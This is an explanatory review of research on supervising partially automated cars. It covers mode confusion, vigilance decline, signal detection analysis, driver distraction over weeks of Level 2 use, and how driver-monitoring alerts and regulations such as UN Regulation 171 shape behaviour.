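In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, Victoria Banks and colleagues analysed video of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England, for about 40 minutes each. All had used driver assistance before. They were given a short introduction to Autopilot and reminded that they were responsible for the car, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

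Four of the 12 drivers misjudged which mode the car was in, on five occasions in total. One wanted to see whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit, and kept their hands hovering by the wheel. A small touch had already switched the system off, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car missed the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". The driver was alert and ready to intervene, but apparently hadn't realised that Autopilot was off.

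The car displayed its "hold steering wheel" message 20 times, to 11 of the 12 drivers. At the time, the message appeared only after 60 seconds without input from the driver. Drivers did not respond to seven of the warnings for another 15 seconds, until a tone sounded. The tone confused one driver, who put their hands back on the wheel only when the safety driver told them to.

Banks and colleagues concluded that drivers had become complacent and trusted the system too much. They called prolonged monitoring an impossible task, and recommended either leaving steering or speed control with the driver or removing the driver from the task entirely. The mode errors are good evidence that drivers were confused, but the hands-free driving is weaker evidence that they were complacent. Without eye-tracking, the researchers could not establish how closely drivers were watching the road, and in the Swedish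 track experiments, holding the wheel made little difference to whether drivers crashed. The sample was also small, and the original study prompted drivers to hand over and resume control at certain points.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) examined what happens when one car offers several levels of automation. In September 2022, 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and a Level 3 mode simulated by a hidden driver in the back seat. All regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. The researchers filmed them, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

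| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off unintentionally | 6 | 3 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2, where the rules required them on | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3, where it was unnecessary | 12 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. The paper puts the number of people who did this at four in the text but 15 in a table.

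Some of these actions have more than one explanation. A driver who let go of the wheel in Level 2 might have thought the car was in Level 3, misunderstood the instructions or wanted to test the system. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like a test. Kim and colleagues also suggest that time in Level 3 may have raised drivers' trust, which they carried over into Level 2 even when they knew the mode had changed. Holding the wheel in Level 3 was harmless and could equally have been caution.

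The uncertainty after takeover requests had a clearer cause. Two of the three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it returned to manual control. Their expectation was reasonable, and a brighter dashboard icon would not have corrected it. Better displays may still help in other cases. Drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 seven times when the display had a small hands-on icon and four times when it had a large image of a hand on the wheel. With so few drivers, that difference could easily be due to chance. It is dangerous for drivers to learn from the car's behavior that the automation has switched off. In an earlier on-road study that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers often found out by noticing the car's speed, for example when it failed to slow down.

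### Learning from the car's mistakes

Drivers might not need to be taught these limits, because they can learn them by using the car. If the system often drifts in its lane, the driver learns what a failure looks like, where it happens and how it feels through the wheel. The owner's manual describes the same limit in a sentence the driver may have read months earlier.

Some evidence from Tesla owners supports this view. A London School of Economics blog post describes a group of Autopilot users who had learned how the system might behave in different situations and prepared their own responses. They became more confident that they could cope, and their trust held steady or grew. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of Tesla's driver-supervised Full Self-Driving Beta said it was easy to take over, because if your hands are on the wheel, a sudden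 jerk from the system makes you disengage it automatically. Another Tesla user recalled not paying attention when they first used the car, until the system switched itself off.

Knowing the automation's limits can also change how people supervise it. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations where the automation would fail. When a failure was predictable, they changed how they monitored beforehand, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when it was unpredictable. Every driver received the training, so the experiment does not show whether they could have learned the same from experience.

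But drivers do not all learn the same thing from experience. The LSE post describes a second group of Autopilot users who had met similar problems but were much less sure when the system might behave unexpectedly. They kept using it despite the stress. In the Warwickshire study, Autopilot sounded a collision warning for a stationary car in a separate turning lane, which a manual driver would not have considered a hazard. The driver took over and did not use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The false alarm reduced the driver's trust without showing which real hazards the car would miss.

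A driver can learn from an error only if they notice it and work out its cause. In Kim and colleagues' study, all three cases of confusion after a takeover request happened at the first request, so drivers seem to have learned quickly how the handover worked. But those who accidentally switched off Level 2 tended to do it again. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Kim and colleagues warn that drivers who do not understand the cause may keep repeating their errors.

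### What happens when mistakes become rare

As systems improve, drivers see fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a system fails in a certain kind of situation with probability *p*, independently each time. A driver who meets the situation *n* times has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never seeing a failure. If the system fails one time in ten, a driver who meets the situation 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of never seeing it fail. If it fails one time in a thousand, that chance is about 95%.

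Most drivers of the better system would therefore have seen only successes, and would naturally expect another. Drivers in the Volvo experiments were in a similar position, because they had heard about the limits beforehand but then watched the car drive for half an hour without an error. They may have found that experience more persuasive than the instructions.

The problem is worse because drivers seem to do most of their learning early. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers' understanding and use of a system changed little after a short initial period. Drivers would encounter a fault that occurs every few minutes during that period, but probably not one that occurs once a year. Banks and colleagues note that software updates can also subtly change how a system behaves, so a limit the driver learned correctly may no longer apply.

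A driver may get little help when the system reaches such a limit. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash on a Chinese urban expressway in December 2022. At 11 p.m., under good street lighting, a car using Level 2 assistance approached temporary roadworks in its lane. It gave no warning, braked and steered only as it reached the site, and hit a works vehicle. The researchers blamed both the missing warning and the driver's overreliance on the system.

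Rarer errors do not necessarily make driving more dangerous. The risk depends on how often the system fails multiplied by the chance that the driver misses a failure. If failures became a hundred times rarer, the total risk would rise only if drivers became more than a hundred times as likely to miss each one. The track experiments measured only how often drivers missed a failure, and only after one error-free half hour, so they don't show whether a more reliable system is safer overall.

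Messages from the car could teach drivers some of what they no longer learn from its mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest messages that explain why a system has switched off or will not switch on, which would help the drivers who kept pressing the wrong pedal or button. Such messages would be less help to a driver approaching a stopped car that the system has not detected, because the undetected car would not trigger a message.

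## Sustained attention to rare events

A supervising driver has to spot a stopped car that the automation has missed, perhaps after an hour in which nothing happened. Psychologists call this ability vigilance. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as maintaining attention and detecting relevant signals over prolonged periods. A vigilance decrement occurs when people detect fewer rare events, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they keep watch.

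### Mackworth's clock

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in the 1940s, when radar operators searching for submarines were missing echoes on their screens. He built a dial with a single pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, but over a two-hour watch, observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly after that.

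Later experiments found a similar pattern. According to *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward's (2021) review of vigilance research on partially automated cars, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90. If supervising a car resembles watching the clock, an ordinary commute is long enough for most of the loss to occur. The two might be alike because, according to the review, performance is more likely to decline when a task is long and undemanding and seldom requires a response. Those conditions are typical of a quiet motorway with the automation on.

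### Distraction, drowsiness and boredom

Mackworth defined the decrement broadly, as "deterioration in human performance resulting from adverse working conditions" (quoted in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*). This definition could also cover a driver who is short of sleep or looking at a phone. A narrower one is more useful here because these problems have different remedies.

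A driver is distracted when something else, such as a message, takes their attention. But vigilance can also fail in a driver who has put the phone away, is looking at the road and wants to do the job well.

Drowsiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which depends largely on the time of day and how long someone has been awake. A well-rested person can still miss double jumps on Mackworth's clock. But supervision can reveal drowsiness that was already there. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people in simulators who supervised a self-driving car with people who drove manually, and concluded that manual driving had been masking sleepiness. A tired driver might therefore feel alert on the slip road and become sleepy soon after the car takes over the steering.

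Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting something more interesting to do. A bored driver may still catch every hazard.

Vigilance decrement, distraction and drowsiness often occur together. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes people in a vigilance decrement as vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness. McWilliams and Ward tried to isolate the decrement by excluding studies in which drivers did other tasks and avoiding those that focused on sleepiness.

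### Forty minutes of watching for hazards

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, psychologists then at Texas Tech University, tested whether drivers' vigilance declines over time. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for roadway hazards that automation may be ill equipped to detect. According to McWilliams and Ward's table of the research, the study had 22 participants and 15 critical events.

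Participants' reactions slowed as the drive went on, and they detected far fewer hazards. By the end, detections had fallen by about 30%, according to press accounts. Participants rated monitoring the automated car as demanding and distressing, and found it hard to stay engaged. The researchers concluded that the performance losses, workload and stress were similar to those in traditional vigilance tasks.

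Their follow-up varied the demands of the monitoring task. According to a summary from Rice University, where DeLucia had moved, 60 licensed drivers watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections and were intruding into the driver's lane. They had to tell these apart from vehicles that had stopped safely. The researchers told the drivers in advance that the automated car could not detect the dangerous ones.

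Drivers' accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best about 88%, so drivers were already missing hazards or misjudging vehicles. Regular breaks might prevent some of the later decline, but they would not prevent those early errors.

The researchers gave more than one explanation. DeLucia suggested in Rice's summary that people may get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. Greenlee told KTTZ, a Texas radio station, that people are bad at paying attention for long periods and at detecting rare, unpredictable events. A vivid demonstration of what the car misses may help a complacent driver, but a driver who cannot keep watching needs shorter periods of monitoring.

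The 2018 experiment had no manual driving group. People also tire when they drive themselves, so a decline during automated driving does not prove that supervision is harder to sustain. The team later compared the two and reported that vigilance declines more during automated driving (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*). This is stronger evidence for the Delft claim than the original study because it separates the effect of supervising from the effect of a long drive.

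### Why attention might fail

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decrement. The table sets out four explanations and what each would lead us to expect in a car.

| Explanation | What changes in the driver | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Continuous monitoring uses up attention faster than the driver can restore it | Harder monitoring makes the decline steeper, drivers report high workload, and rest helps |
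| Underload | Attentional capacity shrinks when the task demands little | More automation makes a sudden demand harder to meet, and moderate extra work helps |
| Mind-wandering | Attention turns to the driver's own thoughts | Misses coincide with unrelated thoughts, and a more interesting task helps |
| Reduced expectation | The driver learns that hazards are rare and wants more evidence before responding | Missed hazards rise while needless responses fall, and more frequent hazards help |

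Greenlee and colleagues' findings on workload and stress fit the idea of depletion. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) cites the follow-up as evidence that too much arousal during monitoring can bring on fatigue and the decrement sooner.

McWilliams and Ward, however, report that drivers often rate their workload lower after partially automated driving than after manual driving. Different tasks may partly explain why this finding conflicts with the follow-up's. Participants in the follow-up had to judge vehicle after vehicle at intersections, while many other experiments involve a monotonous motorway and a single emergency. Supervising in city traffic may be closer to the follow-up's task, and supervising on an empty motorway at night may be closer to those other experiments.

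The ergonomics researchers Mark Young and Neville Stanton developed the underload explanation. In 2002 they proposed that attentional capacity adjusts to the demands of a task. They argued that if a car does most of the driving, the driver's capacity shrinks and may not recover quickly enough when the car makes a mistake.

Young and Stanton tested people in a driving simulator with different amounts of automation. When the driving allowed it, participants also compared pairs of shapes in a corner of the screen. With more automation, they had longer to look at the shapes but got fewer answers right per second of looking. Young and Stanton interpreted this as a smaller capacity for attention. It could also mean that people with plenty of time saw no reason to hurry.

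They then asked whether driving skill alters the effect. Automating the steering removes little mental work for an experienced driver, who steers with little thought, but it relieves a learner of a demanding task. *What's skill got to do with it?* describes an experiment that combined four levels of driver skill with four levels of automation. Skill had little effect on how drivers rated their workload, but it did change the effect of automation on the secondary task. In their 2007 paper on this work, Young and Stanton reported that attentional capacity and workload were directly related at almost every skill level. Skill at handling a car therefore does not seem to protect a driver from underload, which supports the Delft group's distinction between handling and supervision.

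Depletion and underload are hard to test against each other because some versions of the two make the same prediction. McWilliams and Ward describe "passive fatigue", in which even an easy task drains attention because staying focused on it takes effort. If so, a monotonous drive could both underload and exhaust the driver. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, likewise treats passive monitoring as a cause of the decrement, alongside depletion from active work.

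Drivers also report more mind-wandering after partially automated driving than after manual driving, according to McWilliams and Ward. Their thoughts may wander because the task is dull or because they are too tired to concentrate, so these reports do not rule out the other explanations. Questionnaires after a drive also rely on people remembering when they stopped paying attention, which is hard to notice at the time.

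The evidence for reduced expectation comes mainly from laboratory work. In the 1960s the British psychologists Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley varied how often signals appeared during practice. When signals then became rare, people who had practised with frequent signals showed a larger decline in detecting them over time. Some of the decline seen in laboratories may therefore come from people correcting a mistaken expectation. Airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners keep expecting to find one, but a carmaker could hardly put stopped cars on a motorway to keep drivers expecting them.

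### Seeing the hazard and deciding to respond

Suppose a driver responds to 90% of hazards at the start of a trip and to 63% at the end. The driver may have become worse at recognising hazards, or may need more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations by also counting false alarms, which are responses to harmless situations. In a Level 2 car, a false alarm might be braking for a vehicle that the system had already detected.

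The theory assumes that every situation gives the driver some amount of evidence of danger. Hazards produce more evidence on average than harmless situations, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart they are. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the driver requires before responding. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

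c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A criterion of 0 means that the driver favours neither kind of error, and a positive value means that the driver is reluctant to respond. The figures below are invented.

| Driver | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if mainly less ready to respond | 63% | 2% | 2.39 | 0.86 |
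| Later, if much less able to tell hazards apart | 63% | 10% | 1.61 | 0.47 |

The driver in the second row distinguishes hazards from harmless situations almost as well as before, but has become much less ready to respond. The driver in the third row has lost over a third of the original sensitivity. Both miss the same number of hazards, so we cannot tell from a fall in detections which change has occurred. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures in Rice University's summary either, because they do not separate missed hazards from false alarms.

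In the Volvo track experiments, drivers watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to act. The results suggest that readiness to respond matters. But each driver met only one obstacle, so the results are not enough to calculate an individual's sensitivity or criterion.

Becoming reluctant to respond can even be reasonable. Suppose a driver has a d′ of 2.5 and one suspicious situation in 100 is a real hazard. If the driver considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best strategy is to respond only to strong evidence, with a criterion of about 1.84. The driver would then judge almost every situation correctly but respond to only 28% of the real hazards.

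On the road, a miss is much worse than a moment of unnecessary braking. If the same driver considers a miss 99 times as bad, the best criterion returns to 0 and the hit rate rises to 89%, but the driver also intervenes in about one in ten harmless situations. Someone who did that on every trip would probably stop using the system or annoy the driver behind. Telling drivers to be more careful can therefore reduce misses without changing their eyesight or understanding, but it also leads to more unnecessary interventions.

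### From the simulator to the road

Laboratory findings may not carry over to real driving. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study driving vigilance. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and on-road experiments. Road studies are also scarce. Only two of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table report them, one with 22 drivers and 60-minute drives, and the other with ten drivers and drives of about 13 minutes.

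A simulator removes physical danger, which may make people less motivated to watch. Participants in Greenlee's experiments also reported hazards by pressing a button, which takes less judgement than deciding whether to brake or change lanes. A button press can also become a habit. Railways have long required train drivers to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals, and *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* notes that drivers can learn to do this automatically while their vigilance declines. Greenlee's participants had to identify a hazard before pressing, so their responses gave more information about their attention than a train driver's routine acknowledgement does.

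Hazards are also unnaturally frequent in experiments. Fifteen events in 40 minutes is one every two to three minutes. McWilliams and Ward cite an on-road analysis of an advanced partially automated car in which the driver had to interact with the system only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 mph. Frequent hazards may keep participants expecting the next one, which would make experiments underestimate how many hazards drivers miss on the road. But having to assess one vehicle after another may tire people faster than a motorway would, which would exaggerate the decline.

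Not every simulator study finds a simple decline in attention. In the experiment reported in *Mind the road* (2025), 28 people completed two one-hour drives while researchers recorded their brain activity. Neither time nor driving mode had an overall effect, although the effect of time differed between manual and automated driving. Shorter experiments are less informative. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* used ten-minute drives and cautions that changes may take longer to appear in a real car.

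Biondi, Lohani and colleagues compared people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads with and without Autopilot. Drivers using Autopilot were less physiologically activated and, in a peripheral detection task, responded more slowly to signals at the edge of their vision. This fits the idea that automation makes drivers less alert.

Strayer and colleagues had 48 people drive each of four Level 2 cars (a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90) on two interstate highways. These drivers also responded more slowly and missed more signals with the automation on, but the researchers drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that drivers were paying more attention to the road and had less left for the detection task. Brain recordings supported this interpretation. Parietal alpha activity, which tends to increase when people pay less attention to their surroundings, was lower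 with the automation on.

The differences were tiny, accounting for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure. Strayer and colleagues concluded that automation made no meaningful difference to arousal or workload, and said the study was large enough to have detected one. Having a researcher in the car could have kept participants alert, as could the automated driving itself, which they found slightly more exciting and nerve-racking. The researchers warned that drivers might behave differently alone or after months of use.

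An average over a whole drive can also hide a decline within it. Another on-road comparison of the same four models tracked responses over eight consecutive periods and found that they deteriorated more during automated driving than during manual driving. This is harder to explain by increasing attention to the road, since drivers would have to become more absorbed in it as an uneventful trip continued. It is the best on-road evidence for a decrement, but such detection tasks usually present a signal every few seconds, and the signals have nothing to do with the traffic. A driver might respond slowly to them and still notice a stopped car.

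A study of longer use had less worrying results. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, gave people one of five Level 2 cars for their daily commute for six to eight weeks, and cameras recorded their faces and hands. The researchers told them not to use automation one day a week, for comparison on the same kind of trip. Automation did not significantly increase visible fatigue or fidgeting, which the researchers treated as a possible sign of mind-wandering.

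The weekly comparison is valuable because drivers choose when to switch automation on. Participants tended to use it on undemanding roads, where they were already at risk of fatigue. If researchers simply compared automated with manual stretches, they could blame the system for tiredness caused by a dull road. Commuters can also turn on the radio or take back the wheel when they feel their attention slipping, but many experiments prevent this.

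A driver can look alert and still miss a hazard. Cooper and colleagues found little sign that ordinary commuters became tired or restless, but they did not measure how many rare hazards those commuters would have noticed. Researchers could not safely test this by placing stopped cars on a public motorway. The track experiments came closer, but most gave each driver only one critical event, which cannot show a decline over time. Simulator studies give fairly strong evidence that detection declines, but it remains uncertain how large the decline is on the road, and perhaps whether it occurs there for rare hazards.

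### When a better system is only slightly safer

As systems improve, drivers have fewer failures to catch but may miss a larger share of them. If a system fails once every *M* miles on average and its driver misses a proportion *q* of those failures, the average distance between unhandled failures is *M*/*q* miles.

| Miles between system failures | Failures the driver misses | Miles between unhandled failures |
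|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |

Failures are a hundred times rarer in the last system than in the first, but the car is only five times safer because the driver is twenty times as likely to miss one. The middle system is less safe than the first. It fails a tenth as often, but the driver is already twenty times as likely to miss a failure, so unhandled failures are twice as common.

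The danger therefore depends on how quickly drivers lose vigilance as failures become rarer. If they became inattentive only once failures were extremely rare, every improvement might still make the car safer. But if they lost most of their vigilance early, making a system much more reliable could temporarily increase the number of unhandled failures. Further improvements would eventually help again, because the share of failures that drivers miss cannot exceed 100%.

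The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally dangerous, but a car may drift slightly over a lane line much more often than it fails to brake for a stopped vehicle. Engineers might eliminate the frequent, mild errors first and leave the most dangerous ones.

Carmakers can count how often their systems fail in testing and how often drivers take over. The proportion of failures that drivers miss is harder to measure, because many missed failures have no consequences. If the car drifts out of its lane on an empty road and then corrects itself, a driver who was not watching cannot report it.

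## Distraction over weeks of use, and what driver monitoring changes

A driver whose attention has faded after an hour of watching the road and a driver who is typing a message may both miss a stopped car. A warning to look at the road helps the driver who is typing, but gives no new information to the one who is already looking there.

Field studies measure how often drivers do other things over weeks of using a partially automated car. Researchers film the drivers and count visual-manual activities, which occupy the eyes or hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

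### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US motor insurers, ran two such studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In one, 29 people from the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compares what these drivers did on motorways when driving manually and when using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Drivers chose when to use the system, and it required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

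Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept lane centring active on more stretches of road, and group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on warnings more insistent. The table shows the share of time each group spent on visual-manual activities and how many hours of Pilot Assist driving the figures are based on.

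| Group and period | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3 and 4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3 and 4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1 and 2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3 and 4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, Groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving, but in the second they did more than three times as much as in the first. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on such activities from the start.

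The early restraint is relevant to the Delft claim because people who could leave their phones and sandwiches alone in the first two weeks had presumably not lost that ability by the fourth. The change looks more like growing trust or willingness to take risks than a missing skill.

The groups also changed in different ways. Drivers in group A let go of the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. Those in group B almost never let go, but the share of their Pilot Assist time spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1% to 24%. In group C, most of the activity involved phones or the car's own controls.

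These figures are uncertain, partly because group B's second fortnight includes only about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving by ten people. IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reports that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the second fortnight, but not of the whole month for groups A and B. When the percentages are weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual driving time on visual-manual activities over the month, and group B spent about 11% and 12%.

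Group C supplied most of the Pilot Assist data, but its measure of distraction is broad. Drivers in the group held a phone for 9% of their total driving time, but typed on one or otherwise manipulated it for only 0.5%. The measure also counted pressing buttons on the steering wheel, where Volvo puts the Pilot Assist controls.

The researchers also cannot say why group C behaved differently. Its members had newer software, drove more on motorways, and received training that stressed the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may have encouraged distraction sooner.

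Other field research has mostly had similar results. Reagan and colleagues cite naturalistic studies, which film everyday driving, that found drivers using Level 2 systems spent more time looking down or inside the car. But they also cite McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks with Level 2 cars and found that their mental workload was higher with the automation on than off. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced users have attention to spare.

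Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that distraction should be less dangerous while the car holds its lane and distance, though research has not yet shown this. In the first fortnight, Group C spent about twice as much time distracted with Pilot Assist as without it, so the system would have had to halve the risk of each distracted minute to cancel out the increase.

### Learning when the reminder comes

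A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is paying attention, and issues alerts when the driver seems not to be. The other IIHS and MIT study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), examined how drivers adapt to such a system. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. They then drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

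Autopilot at that time did not use the camera in the cabin. A sensor measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the software treated a small force as a sign that the driver's hands were there. If it detected none for a while, the alerts began:

- A small icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. There was no sound, and this stage lasted up to about 15 seconds.
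- The hands in the icon turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded, followed by a double tone if the driver still did nothing.
- The tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost access to automated steering for the rest of the trip. This last step is called a lockout.

A driver could end the alerts before that point by nudging the wheel or turning a scroll wheel on it. The system could also skip stages, and three times it went straight from the silent alert to the last stage.

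The table shows how the alerts changed over the month. The first two columns are estimated rates per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on.

| Week | Silent alert only | Escalated alerts | Lockouts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the weeks, drivers triggered more first alerts but let fewer escalate. They had learned how long they could ignore the system before anything unpleasant happened. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1, but only 43% by week 4. They also came to let go of the wheel about a second sooner, on average, after an alert ended. In the seconds around the silent alerts, the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points over the month, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

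This is evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. Drivers ignored the alerts for long spells less often, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating alerts work both in the moment and over time. But everyone in the study drove with the alerts, so it cannot show how drivers would have behaved without them. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general. The researchers also analysed only the alerts and up to ten seconds either side, so drivers' attentiveness during the rest of each trip is unknown.

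Frequent short lapses may be safer than rare long ones, since crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. But the lapses may come so close together that the moments of attention between them are too short to help much. A driver who looks up for a second, nudges the wheel and looks down again passes the sensor's check but has hardly any time to work out whether the traffic ahead is stopping.

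### From the steering wheel to the eyes

Torque is a poor measure of attention because relying on it can cause both false alarms and missed lapses. In 52% of the silent alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but apparently not turning it enough. Drivers also stopped 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which Tesla owners described defeating the sensors. Some other cars use capacitive sensors, which detect a hand's touch without any turning force, but a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking.

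Alerts can take attention from the road. Before a silent alert, drivers in the Tesla study looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time. During the alert, this fell to 56%, and time spent looking at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%.

A camera-based system comes closer to measuring supervision. According to Dnews' *Τι αλλάζει σε όλα τα νέα αυτοκίνητα σε Ελλάδα και Ευρώπη*, a Greek news report, the camera usually sits on the steering column, the interior mirror or the pillar beside the windscreen, and works with infrared sensors. Software estimates head position and gaze direction to determine whether the driver is looking at the road or at something else, such as the central screen. A timer runs while the driver looks away and triggers a warning at a set limit.

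UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for approving Level 2 systems, sets such limits. It requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. The table shows the latest time each step may come at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. These times are running totals of the separate limits in the regulation.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
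|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is still looking at the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Alert telling the driver to take control | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 to 30 seconds |

On the motorway trip, the stopped car came into view less than five seconds ahead. A driver who looked down just before that could reach the stopped car before the first request was due. Manufacturers may warn earlier, and the car's emergency braking might activate.

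The regulation also requires a driver who looks back to look at a relevant area, such as the road, for long enough to suit the situation, and for at least 200 milliseconds. If a system accepted that minimum every time, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance back for 0.2 seconds and repeat the cycle, spending 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without triggering a request. To prevent this, the regulation requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road or warning immediately, but leaves the details to them.

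### Why eyes on the road are not enough

A camera can detect fairly well when a driver is not supervising, because someone reading a phone cannot also be watching for a stopped car. Confirming that a driver is supervising is much harder, because the driver has to look at the road, recognise the hazard, judge whether the car will deal with it and act in time, and the camera observes only the first of these steps.

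In the Volvo track experiments in Sweden, almost all the drivers who crashed were watching the road but expected the car to react. BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor the driver's gaze, but it did not prevent either of the fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated.

UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems check for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task. It also asks manufacturers to add a further check, such as one to rule out drowsiness, when the driver has given no input for a long time.

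Gaze monitoring therefore works better against unwillingness to watch the road than against missing knowledge or limited attention. It may still help drivers who are trying to watch, because someone who has kept their eyes on the road for the past ten minutes is more likely to know where the surrounding traffic is.

### Stricter alerts, lockouts and shared steering

Because some drivers exploit the time before a warning, Mueller and colleagues suggest earlier alerts and faster escalation, though they stress that this needs testing. They also suggest that the system alert drivers sooner if they have already triggered several alerts on that trip. These changes could give attentive drivers so many needless warnings that they stop taking them seriously or stop using the system. With torque sensing, half the warnings already went to people with a hand on the wheel. A camera might allow stricter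 limits with fewer of these false alarms.

Lockouts work through a different incentive, because they take away the automation that made the phone seem safe to use. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more. In the Tesla study, three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds. Slowing the car might therefore not have deterred them if they had still been able to use Autopilot, though some may not have understood the message.

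But a lockout penalises a driver for failing to respond to alerts, whatever the reason. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, they were on the wheel when the first alert began. A sleepy driver could also miss the alerts, and would then have to drive the rest of the way without automated steering. On a long night drive, a car needs a way to persuade its driver to stop and rest, as well as a way to prevent misuse of the system.

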